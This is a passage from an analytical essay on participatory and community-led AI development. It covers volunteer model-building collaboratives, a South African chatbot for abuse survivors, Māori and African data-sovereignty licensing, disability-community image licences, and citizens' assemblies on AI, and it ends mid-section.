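Newcomers mostly found the three communities through prominent members or the reputation of the host. This favours people who already follow Hugging Face or the Turing Institute, who are likely to work in technology. To reach a wider group, The Turing Way sought out open-science organisations around the world, Mozilla invited partners from the cities where it held its festival, and BigScience ran local events where people gathered data.

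BigScience also approached advocacy groups, national libraries and universities while its goals were still open, and told each one where its expertise would fit. Most of the people it contacted agreed to a video call. The effort seems to have attracted people from a wider range of countries than professions. Akiki and colleagues traced contributors to 38 countries, but most respondents to a survey at the end had a background in computer science, and most said they had worked mainly with other computer scientists. The survey is weak evidence because only 24 people replied, but the result is unsurprising for a project to train a language model.

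Joining the three communities is easier than joining an AI laboratory, which may ask for years of qualifications and several interviews. The communities asked newcomers to sign up to a mailing list, enter a group chat or come to a video call. Many newcomers then stay silent. The leaders whom Ding and colleagues interviewed saw nothing wrong with this, since listening is a safe way to get to know a group.

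That is a sensible attitude, but it means that membership figures are a poor measure of participation. Over 1,200 people registered with BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to its published work from 365 of them, about 30 per cent. SpeakLeash has over 3,500 passive members in its chat and about 100 active ones. The count of 365 BigScience contributors may be too low, because someone who changed a decision by speaking in a meeting might leave no trace in the files.

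Some silent members may also want to speak but find it hard, and tolerating silence does not solve the problems they face. BigScience's respondents complained that English dominated and that latecomers struggled to navigate the many channels and groups. Most of their suggestions for next time were for more steering, more funding or a chance to join earlier.

### Making a first contribution

The Turing Way can use a new co-author at any time, but BigScience and the Mozilla group worked to fixed deadlines, so what a newcomer could do depended on when they joined. For example, a lawyer who joined BigScience after it had settled its licence would have missed the most obvious job.

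GitHub, a website that programmers use to manage changes to shared files, is a hurdle for contributors from other fields. To correct one sentence in the handbook, a hospital ethicist has to open an account, make her own copy of the files, edit the text with its formatting codes and submit a "pull request", a request for a maintainer to check the change and merge it into the original. These steps are routine for programmers, but an ethicist who could correct the sentence in a word processor in a minute may well give up.

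The Turing Way addresses this by pairing newcomers with experienced members who guide them through the process. It also scheduled calls before a joint writing event in May 2026 to teach participants to use GitHub (The Turing Way, 2026). GitHub can still cause trouble for people after they have started contributing. In late 2025 it sent some past contributors an automatic message that they had been "removed as a collaborator", and the community had to explain in *A Note on Recent GitHub Access Changes* (2025) that this was part of a security update.

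Outsiders have fewer ways to help build a model than to help write a handbook. Linåker and colleagues found that people without technical training could check data in their own language, write test questions, document the work or publicise it. Specialists trained the models, and a SpeakLeash developer told the researchers that few people in Poland had the knowledge to do so. This matches the two counts of participatory projects, in which outsiders seldom had a say in the model.

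Community leaders told Ding and colleagues that volunteers want to work on problems they can't work on in their jobs, gain skills and experience in AI, and produce a paper or a talk. Most of BigScience's respondents had joined to learn something or because they believed in its goals. An organiser of Aya, a multilingual project, told Linåker and colleagues that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to volunteer because they knew what it was like to have their language left out of language models.

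Companies gain from this goodwill too. A BigScience organiser said that Hugging Face used what it learned there to develop its website and software, and former contributors took code and techniques to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere. BigScience published its results for everyone, and some volunteers hoped for jobs in the industry, so this isn't necessarily exploitation. But a company with engineers and customers can do far more with a free model than most volunteers can.

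### Coordination work and the right to decide

Volunteer communities need people to find meeting times that suit both Singapore and São Paulo, welcome newcomers, take notes and chase late drafts. Ding and colleagues call this "glue work". People outside a project rarely see it, and it seldom counts towards a research career. The three communities tried to correct this by treating programme and community management as leadership, equal to running a technical group.

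They also gave recognition through authorship and titles. A member of the Mozilla group could become an "AI Builder", a term that Mozilla otherwise uses for data scientists, engineers and product managers. A title is easy to give and may encourage a teacher or a campaigner who has never felt technical enough to lead anything, but it may not impress an employer.

The organisations that hosted BigScience and The Turing Way paid some of the coordinators. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, managed BigScience's programme. The volunteers were supposed to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. When this was too slow to meet a deadline, Hugging Face often used its own resources to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without those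 resources.

Members still had considerable influence over parts of BigScience. They could start working groups, and the first ten proposals grew into 30 groups. The groups on biomedical data and historical texts became separate projects. Participants wrote an ethical charter, chose the languages in the training data, and drew up a licence that sets conditions on how people may use BLOOM. Thirty legal scholars spent a week studying how different countries' laws apply to models like BLOOM.

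Akiki and colleagues admit that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model, but they wanted broad participation for the sake of responsibility and inclusion. Nobody has shown that outsiders made BLOOM more capable, so the case for including them in BigScience depends on their part in decisions about the charter, the licence and the data. These decisions are of some importance, and in most companies a small group of staff would have made them.

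The founders had decided to train a very large model before the volunteers arrived. A volunteer who opposed building another one could have joined the discussion of the charter but could hardly have stopped the project. Other collaboratives also reserve certain decisions for a core group. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that grew out of an online community, has the final word on its two main software libraries because many other teams depend on them. In Mozilla's group, the core leaders selected the projects. Volunteers generally have most influence over projects they started themselves.

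### What interviews with leaders can establish

The five people who wrote the comparison all had ties to the communities they compared. Ding and Steele worked at the Turing Institute, where Steele managed The Turing Way's community. Jernite worked at Hugging Face, Popo ran the working groups at Mozilla, and Akiki was lead author on BigScience's study of itself. These ties gave them access and helped them notice details. The barriers they describe are believable, partly because people who run a community have little reason to invent them.

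It is less certain that the remedies work. Community leaders know the members who stayed, but they probably never heard from someone who gave up on GitHub after an hour. Ding and colleagues did not measure whether members who had a guide contributed again, whether titles led to anything further, or whether people from outside technology progressed as far as programmers did. Mozilla's *Working Groups* quotes members who praise the experience, including one who says their project would not exist without it, but Mozilla chose the quotations.

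The Turing Way could fill some of this gap with little effort. GitHub already records who contributes and when, so the community would only have to ask newcomers what they do for a living and assign guides to some of them at random. Suppose 200 people join in a year, half of them with a background in computing. If 40 people with that background contribute within six months, but only ten without it do, letting anyone join is clearly not enough. If guides then raise the ten to 25, they have halved the difference between the two groups.

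### A chatbot for survivors of abuse

One of the Mozilla group's projects became a public service. In 2020, Leonora Tima's pregnant 19-year-old relative was killed and her body was left beside a highway near Cape Town. The BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy* describes how Tima, who worked in development, responded by creating an app for people facing abuse. Tima's charity, Kwanele: Bringing Women Justice, also wanted a chatbot that would explain South African law in plain language and help survivors report crimes. The charity joined the working group to find people who knew about AI ethics.

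The group held a series of online workshops with people from law, data privacy, digital rights, software, machine learning and women's advocacy. Privacy was a reasonable concern because research summarised by the Mozilla Foundation shows that apps for reporting violence can allow victims' data to reach data brokers. According to Mozilla, the workshops gave Kwanele a strategy for using AI ethically and practical help in building the chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-3. Mozilla doesn't say which features the workshops changed, so it is hard to tell how much the lawyers and advocates influenced the design.

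Kwanele built on GPT-3, so it depended on the model's maker, as users of general-purpose models usually do. OpenAI also controlled the price and how long the model would be available. It switched off the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. By then Kwanele was using GPT-4, as planned in Grand Challenges' grant description, *Kwanele Chat Bot*. GPT-4 was a better model, but it also came from OpenAI and ran only on computers the charity didn't control. A charity starting today could run a downloadable model, such as the ones OpenAI released in August 2025. It would then control where survivors' messages go, though it would still have had no part in training the model.

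#### Release and testing

The chatbot, Zuzi, took longer than planned. In 2023 Media Update expected it to go live by June. *AI chatbot Zuzi helps GBV survivors* (Nakana, undated) described it as already available in the app. In July 2024 the charity, by then renamed Gender Rights in Tech (GRIT), was showing it to staff and students at the University of Cape Town and asking for feedback, according to *GRIT introduces AI chatbot to UCT staff and students* (Julius, 2024). Yet in November 2025 the BBC reported that Zuzi would launch in the app that month. Most likely, people used test versions for a year or two before the full release. According to the charity, the app had 13,000 users and received about 10,000 requests for help in September 2025, but these figures don't show how many people used Zuzi.

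Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes an evaluation before that launch, consisting of two workshops that the research institute held with Mozilla and the charity between November 2023 and February 2024. The 27 participants included six survivors of gender-based violence, eight social workers and service providers, two members of the police, and seven AI researchers and students. In the first workshop, they imagined a survivor called "T" who turns to the chatbot, and worked out what T might ask, what a good answer would be and what could go wrong. In the second, they tried Zuzi with their own scenarios.

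They found that Zuzi repeated itself, misunderstood slang and often missed differences between regional laws. It told users not to share personal details, then asked where they were. Some of its advice suited people with safer lives than many survivors have. "Talk to someone you trust" is little use to a woman with nobody to turn to, and an abuser who checks her phone may find the conversation. One participant said its questions felt like a police interrogation. Others liked it and compared it to an older sister with legal knowledge.

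An engineer who tested only whether Zuzi quoted the law correctly would have missed most of this. The workshops are therefore good evidence that outsiders notice different things, but they offer little evidence that outsiders have influence. The charity's team mainly wanted comments to pass to the developers. It promised fairly modest improvements, such as clearer formatting and better definitions of abuse and consent, and made no formal changes during the assessment. Some participants doubted that AI was the right tool at all, and Data & Society thought the developers may not have been prepared for such questions.

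Kwanele is community-led in the sense that a bereaved relative in Cape Town started it, rather than Mozilla or OpenAI. The survivors involved were still in much the same position as a company's test users. GRIT's team says it asked more than 800 people about phones, social media and what stopped them from seeking help. People told the team that the chatbot, Zuzi, should be like an aunt. This was consultation, though it did shape the chatbot's character.

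The assessment also left out some of the people most at risk. Both sessions were in English, and neither included children or survivors from rural areas outside the charity's network, although many of the scenarios involved children. The assessment was not wholly independent either, because Mozilla had helped to fund the charity as well as mentor it. No study of the released version seems to have appeared, and one is needed. Lisa Vetten, a South African specialist in gender-based violence, told the BBC that she worries about chatbots that give women very confident answers to legal problems. A useful study would check Zuzi's answers against the law and measure whether survivors who used it were more likely to get a protection order.

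### Queer in AI's study of itself

Queer in AI was founded and is run by the people it serves. It grew out of an informal meeting at a large AI conference in 2017. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) report in *Queer In AI* that it has about 870 members from more than 47 countries. It had a president and officers for two years, but gave them up because no small group could represent such a varied community and because prominent queer activists often attract harassment. Any member can now help to organise. Of its 49 active chat channels, only the four that deal with personal information are private.

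Queer in AI has more definite results than the other communities. If a transgender researcher's early papers still carry a former name, each new citation may reveal their history to strangers. Queer in AI and an allied working group campaigned for name-change procedures, which most AI conferences and publishers now have. Queer in AI also built a tool that checks a paper's references against public databases and flags outdated names. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs several leading conferences, has added the tool to its publishing system.

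Conferences sometimes agreed to changes only after Queer in AI threatened to withdraw its events. The conferences wanted those events, which gave the group countervailing power on a small scale. It did not always get the changes it sought, and Ovalle and colleagues say few conferences have adopted its guide to making events inclusive.

Queer in AI also helps people enter the field. Between 2020 and early 2023 it gave 160 people a total of about $128,000 towards graduate school application costs. Most of the 46 who filled in a feedback form said the money let them apply to more programmes, around six on average. Ovalle and colleagues do not report how many won a place. These are changes to the AI profession, and any effect on AI systems would come later and be hard to trace.

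Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that dropping formal ranks did not remove hierarchy, because experienced organisers and paid contractors still steer much of the work, and newcomers find it hard to see who does what. Members need to know English, and meeting times suit Europe and America better than Asia. In a survey of organisers, 70 per cent said they lacked time, and only 25 per cent had received any recognition from a boss or academic adviser. Even so, three quarters said they had found a community that brought them joy, which was why most had joined.

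Queer in AI's reliance on company money is a more awkward problem. In 2022 companies supplied $78,000 of its $96,711 in income, or 81 per cent. In return, sponsors could recruit at its events and see the CVs of members who agreed to share them. The group turned some sponsors away on ethical grounds, and dropping Google in 2021 cost it $20,000 a year, but it could hardly have refused all corporate sponsors.

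This is another study by insiders, and organisers who burned out and left are unlikely to have answered the survey. Its reports of failure are easier to trust than its reports of success, although outsiders can check the conferences' name-change policies.

### What has become of them

BigScience ended on schedule, with a last workshop in May 2022 and the release of BLOOM that July. Members went on to BigCode, which builds models for programming, and BigLAM, which works with data from libraries, archives and museums. Almost 70 per cent of those who answered the final survey said they would join a follow-up project.

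The Turing Way had to change more abruptly. The Alan Turing Institute stopped funding it in June 2025, and The Turing Way's *Get to Know Our Steering Committee* (2025) announced that its paid project lead and community manager roles would end the same month. A steering committee drawn from the volunteers took over its direction, and a new working group took on daily coordination. By March 2026, according to The Turing Way's *Did you miss us?* (2026), volunteers ran everything. They had held 18 online working sessions and three writing events during 2025, and six to eight working groups were active. The handbook's website had 85,000 new readers that year, while the writing event in May 2025 drew a little over 30 participants.

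The community has so far survived the loss of its paid coordinators, which BigScience's experience would not have suggested. A handbook is easier to maintain than a model because it needs no supercomputer and corrections can wait a month. The volunteers have since set up a group to look for new funding, so they don't seem to regard the present arrangement as permanent.

Mozilla's working group had supported 24 projects and drawn members from 56 countries by the Mozilla Foundation's last count. It is unclear whether the group still meets.

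Newer communities were already active when Linåker and colleagues carried out their interviews. The researchers found no community-driven projects among the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria, so they added some from their own knowledge. SpeakLeash trains its Polish models on a public supercomputer, as BigScience did. Masakhane works on African languages. Marin makes its whole model-building process public from the first day and takes contributions through GitHub, so the hospital ethicist would face the same hurdle there as at The Turing Way. Aya, started by Cohere's non-profit arm, asked people to contribute what they already knew of their own languages, and more than 3,000 did.

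## Community control of data and language technology

Aya published its volunteers' data under an open licence, so any company can now train on it without asking them. If a group instead keeps control of its own recordings, anyone who wants them has to ask the group, which can refuse, charge a fee or set conditions. The group can do this without being invited onto a panel.

This kind of influence depends on having something that others want and can't easily get elsewhere. Speakers of a language with few recordings are in a better position to bargain than welfare claimants, who would have little to offer because the welfare office already has their files.

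### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Data sovereignty is a people's authority over data about them, their language or their knowledge. Indigenous peoples' reasons for wanting it predate computers. In the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), Tahu Kukutai, a cofounder of the Māori data sovereignty network, recalls that the British used early colonial censuses to track how well they were assimilating Māori. The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports these peoples' control of their traditional knowledge, but it isn't binding as a treaty is.

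The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, partly in reply to a movement in science for making data as easy to share as possible. CARE stands for four principles:

- **Collective benefit**: the people the data come from should gain from their use as a group.
- **Authority to control**: those people decide who may use the data and how.
- **Responsibility**: whoever works with the data has to show how the work supports the people.
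- **Ethics**: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including in later uses that nobody planned.

Under these principles, a university that wanted to train a model on recordings of tribal elders would need consent from the tribe as well as from each elder, and the tribe would have to benefit. The principles do not specify who speaks for the tribe.

Some Māori are wary of the word "ownership". Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a November workshop by the technologist Amber Craig. Craig treats information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own, but still wants it to stay in Māori hands.

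### Trusts and commons

In a data trust, people hand their data to trustees, who must act in their best interests, while the members of a commons make the decisions themselves. If the university asked a trust for the elders' recordings, five trustees might decide in an afternoon. The members of a commons would vote on the request, or on a rule for all such requests. Members have less to do in a trust, but they depend heavily on the trustees. Trusts also have a legal weakness in Europe, where people can't currently transfer some data rights, such as the right to have data erased, to a trustee.

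The economist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems well. *To be truly participative* identifies four features of commons governance that matter for AI: the community holds the rights to the resource, its members set the rules, the benefits return to them, and they keep governing for as long as the system runs.

Ostrom also found that communities with lasting commons monitor users and punish rule-breakers, mildly at first. This is much harder with data, because nobody sees a company copy a file the way farmers can see who has opened a sluice gate. But copying doesn't deplete data as fishing can deplete a lake, so members of a data commons mainly have to worry about who profits and whether anyone uses the data against them.

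### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a non-profit radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, owned by five iwi, or Māori tribes. From 1867 the government required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and the share of Māori who spoke their own language later fell from 90 to 12 per cent within a generation. The station has broadcast in the language since 1990 and has a large archive of recordings of older speakers. In 2014 it built its own website to put the archive online. Its 2022 account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, objects that uploading recordings to Google's services gives Google the right to make new products from them.

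The station wanted to publish transcripts alongside its interviews with elders, but few people knew the language well enough to write them. A speech recogniser could produce them, but training one normally takes thousands of hours of transcribed speech. Te Hiku avoided the need for transcription by writing sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asking people to read them aloud, which learners could do as well as experts. It offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most, and approached dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours.

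According to the Pulitzer Center, people contributed recordings of their voices partly because they trusted Te Hiku to look after them. A technology company offering the same prize might have received far fewer recordings, though nobody has tested this.

Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open model from Mozilla, and the first version was 86 per cent accurate. Engineers usually report the word error rate, which is

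WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words, and *N* the number of words actually spoken. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. (An error rate of 27 per cent doesn't fit an accuracy of 86, so the two figures probably come from different tests.) *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, puts accuracy at 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech.

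A problem with a new model shows what community control added. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models handled this pronunciation. The new model had a lower error rate but sometimes split such words, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

The error rate can hide a fault like this. Suppose a test has 1,000 words and the old model makes 120 errors. The new model corrects 40 of them but splits ten dialect words in two. Each split counts as one wrong word and one extra word, so the total is 120 − 40 + 20 = 100. The error rate falls from 12 to 10 per cent, even though the new model gets all ten dialect words wrong.

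Te Hiku's language specialists refused to let the model be used. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused it to recognise "h" as plain "h", and fixed the fault with about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and over 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech. The specialists could veto the model itself, a power outsiders almost never have in the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. However, the specialists are Te Hiku's own staff, and other speakers have influence through the five tribes.

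#### The licence and the companies

Te Hiku keeps its data closed and considers each request under Māori custom. It explains that open release would mostly help people who already have the computers and engineers to exploit the data. Under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, users must respect the people the data come from, use the data only in ways those people consented to, and pass any benefit back to them. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that the licence bans uses such as discrimination and surveillance.

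Te Hiku's leaders also oppose companies' attempts to collect Māori language data for their own use. When the language-learning company Duolingo sought such data, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected that outsiders would sell the language back to Māori as a service. His partner Keoni Mahelona, who runs the station's technology, compared this to taking Māori land and selling it back to them.

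Jones and Mahelona nevertheless accept that they will have to work with large companies if they want phones to understand Māori, and they wrote the licence partly to prepare for that. As of 2022, only Te Hiku had used the licence, although the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says it protects all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside bodies. Te Hiku has also relied on government grants, so its independence from technology companies has depended partly on the state.

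### Masakhane's translation work

*Masakhane* (2020) describes how African researchers founded the Masakhane community at a machine learning gathering in 2019 to build translation systems for African languages. The continent has more than 2,000 living languages. In May 2020, Igbo, with 27 million speakers, had 1,487 Wikipedia articles, and Luo, with more than four million, had none. Researchers were also scarce, with African institutions making up only five of the 2,695 affiliations listed at five leading language technology conferences in 2018.

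In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier efforts often failed because the people choosing the texts and judging the results couldn't read the languages. Masakhane, a volunteer collaborative, set no entry requirements and let people change roles. Someone who joined because they wanted school materials in their own language could follow a tutorial, train a small translation model on Google's online computing service, and check its output as a native speaker. Members voted on meeting agendas.

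Within a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. They produced new sets of translated text and benchmarks for over 30 languages. The benchmarks were trained systems with published scores that later systems could try to beat. Speakers also judged the translations for about a third of these languages. Some participants without formal scientific training published papers, and 86.5 per cent of those surveyed said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators.

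The project by Nekoto and colleagues is good evidence that people without technical training can build models, but not that they build better ones. The researchers had no earlier systems to compare with for all the project's languages, and they judged the project mainly by how many people and languages it reached.

#### Licences and money

Masakhane had people and models but owned little of the text it used. *Pan-African Masakhane Initiative hindered by gatekeeping* (Cashdan, 2025) describes how the initiative trained on JW300, a collection of translated religious texts from a Jehovah's Witnesses website, and ran into strict copyright barriers. The owner's control of the text held back African-language research, so more ownership does not always help.

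Recording people directly doesn't give them control of the recordings. Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria explains in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* that copyright in a recording goes to whoever makes it, so villagers who are recorded may later have to pay for products built on their voices.

Okorie's Data Science Law Lab and other African researchers responded with the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, using Masakhane's trouble with JW300 as a case study. *About NOODL*, published by CIPIT, a Nairobi law centre that helped draft the licence, contrasts it with standard open licences, which give all users the same terms. Under NOODL, users in developing countries may use, change and share the data free, but must keep it under the same licence and within developing countries. Users elsewhere must pay royalties or provide some other benefit. This split is rough,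 since it exempts a wealthy company in Lagos but not a small university laboratory in Portugal.

Masakhane now manages grants as well as volunteers. Masakhane African Languages Hub mentions past research funding from the Lacuna Fund and Germany's development agency, GIZ. In January 2026, the Hub offered its own funding for speech data in 18 languages, for image, text and speech data in 40, and for tests of how models perform in real African settings (TechAfrica News, 2026). Grants can pay for work on languages that have no volunteers, but donors may then have more say than members over which languages come first.

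### Three disability organisations write their own licences

Image generators often portray disabled people badly. Better photographs might help, but people have turned photographs of disabled people into jokes and sexual content. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) studied whether a licence could let communities share pictures on their own terms. They worked with three advocacy organisations for people with dwarfism or visual impairments, each of which had collected 400 photographs of its community.

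The researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes, then taught the three leads the basics of copyright in a joint online class. Afterwards, each lead spent an hour filling in a worksheet. They first chose between two standard Creative Commons licences. CC0 allows any use, while CC BY-SA requires users to give credit and to share any altered version on the same terms. The leads then added clauses on permitted uses, banned uses and the community's values.

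All three organisations chose CC BY-SA, but their clauses differed in ways that a lawyer working alone would probably have missed. A Kenyan organisation whose members include many children banned any alteration of the pictures because it had seen people turn such images into memes. Another was open to many uses, perhaps including commercial ones, but not to surveillance or profiling. An organisation for people with dwarfism banned use by drug companies, which had wanted to use its materials to market treatments. It also banned use by entertainers, specifically naming wrestling and circus acts.

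These clauses conflict with the base licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone alter and sell the material. The Kenyan organisation forbids alteration, and the dwarfism organisation forbids use by for-profit companies. In a dispute, a judge might have to decide which terms prevail.

The organisations also had less freedom than the worksheet suggests. Their paid contract asked them to publish the finished pictures openly, so they could set conditions on release but had already agreed to release the pictures. One person from each organisation made the choices, with a researcher available to explain. Three of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in better training images. Choksi and colleagues didn't track what happened to the licences afterwards, so their study shows that people without legal training can write such terms but not that anyone obeys them.

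### Who governs a system after launch

A licence covers how others use the data, but it doesn't settle who decides whether developers may retrain a finished system or extend it to new places. *To be truly participative* distinguishes methods for involving people in design from "infrastructure", its term for the lasting arrangements that let people keep their authority once the system is running.

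Two projects are testing community control of data and language technology. In Malawi, researchers from New York University and local partners are building a system for reporting crises by voice. Community councils are meant to oversee how the system handles data, when its model changes and where it is used. In the Philippines, a project with Kalinga State University is meant to let Indigenous communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge.

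Both trials are at an early stage and have no results yet. Besides the cost of meetings and translation, they face a conflict between speed and consent. If floods knock out a road in Malawi, the operators can't wait three weeks for a council to approve a change. The proposed solution is to separate decisions that are truly urgent from those that only look urgent to engineers. This would probably work if the council defined emergencies in advance. For example, it might let operators make emergency changes that lapse after 14 days unless it renews them. If the operators decide what counts as an emergency, the council will have little authority.

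### Enforcing a licence after scraping

Much Indigenous language data is already out of its speakers' control. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in technology ethics, told Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2025) that corporations already have the language. On its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku cites Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on audio from the web, as a case of colonisation and refers to its own critique of the model. Removing one language's recordings from a trained model is difficult, and companies seldom publish enough about their data for anyone to prove what they used. Some countries also let developers train on copyrighted work without permission.

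The Kenyan project lead asked Choksi and colleagues whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would follow them. They more or less are for someone who means harm, but they matter more to companies with lawyers and reputations, and they give an organisation grounds to demand that a website remove its pictures. Choksi and colleagues also want hosting platforms to log who downloads a dataset, which would provide some of the monitoring that Ostrom's farmers could do by eye.

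A community protects its data better by keeping the data itself than by releasing it under a licence. Te Hiku has kept its archive on its own platform and lets outsiders use many of its tools over the internet without giving them the underlying recordings. This protects the recordings it hasn't released, but a company can still pay individual speakers to make new ones.

### Deciding for a community

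One hard question for data sovereignty is whether a Māori speaker may sell her own voice. The Spinoff quotes one Māori view that information about a family or tribe is collective, and that individual ownership of data is a European idea. Yet Te Hiku assured the people who recorded sentences that they still owned their audio. These positions can both be true if a voice belongs to one person and the language to everyone who speaks it, but a recording contains both the voice and the language.

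Te Hiku also has its own interests. Taiuru called its work amazing but noted that it had a conflict of interest in speaking out against Lionbridge, a translation company, presumably because both wanted Māori recordings. By the definitions above, Te Hiku is closer to a trust than a commons. Its trustees represent the five tribes, whose elders endorsed its move into digital work at a 2013 meeting. But Te Hiku revises the licence itself, and most Māori belong to other tribes.

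The problem is greater where one project covers many peoples. Carnegie Endowment (2024), drawing on Masakhane and two other African projects, describes communities with distinct and often conflicting interests. Even a single organisation can be divided, as when the dwarfism organisation's elected board struggled to get its own conference committee to share members' registration data.

In a second Māori project, Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato has built a synthetic voice from the speech of a woman named Katipa, and is discussing with her three tribes how they might replace the university as its guardians. Tribes with recognised leaders can take on this role. People with dwarfism have no equivalent body, but their associations can at least publish who makes decisions and let members vote those people out. This is imperfect, but speakers of a language have no vote at all on what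 a technology company does with it.

### The price of holding data back

If Te Hiku withholds 5,000 hours of speech from large companies, those companies' products may understand Māori less well, which would hurt Māori speakers who use ordinary phones. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that having a website that reads text aloud is not the same as having the tool on everybody's phone.

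IEEE Spectrum reports that ChatGPT now answers fluently in Māori, which weakens an argument that defenders of local models used to make, that global models were hopeless at small languages. Chatham House cites a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored zero on translation involving Zulu, but that model is now several generations old. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, repeats a report that Te Hiku's speech recogniser beat those of large technology companies, but two years later the comparison would need to be repeated.

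A better reply is that a widely used assistant could displace regional speech, such as the northern "h", even if it made no mistakes, because ChatGPT writes the standard form of Māori used in schools and on television. Te Hiku's specialists stopped a model over that sound, and a company serving hundreds of languages has little reason to do the same. Holding data back also gives a community something to trade. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Google gave Keegan's project money without restrictions, so a large company will sometimes fund work it doesn't control.

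How much a community should restrict its language data probably depends on what technology the language lacks. Māori already has a capable speech recogniser and fluent chatbots, so its speakers can hold back data while they negotiate over dialect and profit. Speakers of a language like Luo, which had no Wikipedia articles in 2020, may gain more from letting anyone use the first thousand hours of recorded speech, provided that they make that choice themselves.

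## Representation by lot: citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly, which American organisers often call a civic assembly, is a group of residents chosen by lot who study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. The residents of a county already have a council, but few councillors won their seats by campaigning on AI, and most residents have never told the council what they think of it. A tribe, by contrast, has recognised leaders who can answer when a company asks for its recordings.

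Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and citizens' assemblies choose their members the same way. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method, cites an OECD count of 733 such exercises between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects from abortion and same-sex marriage to town planning. Assemblies on AI are still rare.

### What a lottery represents

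A citizens' assembly as a whole represents the county because it contains roughly the same mix of people. Its individual members have no authority to speak for anyone else, because nobody chose them and nobody can remove them. By contrast, an elected councillor represents residents because they voted for her and can vote her out, and a patients' association represents its members because they joined it.

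Members have no donors and no seat to defend, and a company can't lobby them in advance because nobody knows who they will be. A lottery also reaches people whom no interest group represents. If the county held a hearing on chatbots, a software trade body and a civil liberties group would probably send someone, but a night-shift worker who occasionally needs a building permit would not attend. On the other hand, both groups know the subject and will still be there a year later to check what the county did.

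Forty people are far too few for an opinion poll. If half of all residents support a rule, the share in a random sample of *n* people will fall, about 19 times out of 20, within

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

of one half. That is about 15 percentage points for 40 people and 3 for 1,000. But a poll records what people think of a proposal they may never have heard of before. As Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out, polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals. An assembly can hear evidence, find out that a proposal won't work and write a better one.

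After 40 hours of study, though, members no longer think like neighbours who haven't studied the issue. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has argued that expecting everyone else to go along with such a group means asking them to defer blindly to people they didn't choose. This objection is strong against an assembly that makes law by itself, but weaker when an assembly advises an elected council and publishes its reasons, because anyone can read the reasons and disagree.

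A lottery can also leave out small groups. If 2 per cent of residents are deaf, a random panel of 40 has about a 45 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including no deaf person. Selection by lot therefore suits questions that affect most residents in similar ways. A panel on the hospital's triage model would do better to reserve seats for patients with sickle cell disease.

### From 10,000 letters to 40 seats

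Organisers usually begin by posting invitations to addresses picked at random. If a county sends 10,000 letters for an assembly of 40 and 3 per cent of the recipients say yes, it has 300 volunteers. The volunteers give details such as their age, education and neighbourhood, and the organisers hold a second lottery with quotas so that the 40 members match the census on those details.

Suppose an assembly has 40 seats, 300 volunteers, and quotas that match the ages of residents. A quarter of residents are under 35, so that group gets ten seats, but only 40 volunteers are that young. A fifth of residents are over 65, so they get eight seats, but 120 volunteers are in that group. The quotas give each young volunteer a one in four chance of a seat and each older volunteer a one in 15 chance, which makes up for young people's reluctance to volunteer.

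Quotas can do the same for income, but not for interest in the subject. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 recipients care strongly about AI. If 9 per cent of them volunteer, and 1.5 per cent of the other 8,000 do, there will be 180 keen volunteers and 120 others. An assembly of 40 drawn from this pool will have about 24 keen members, while a cross-section of the recipients would have eight. The assembly can still match the census on age and income.

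Some organisers add a quota for opinions. Climate Assembly UK, which House of Commons committees commissioned, used one in 2020 for how worried people were about climate change. This stops enthusiasts or opponents from taking all the places. But people who don't care about AI and volunteer anyway are probably unlike the many who don't care and ignored the invitation.

#### Choosing among the volunteers

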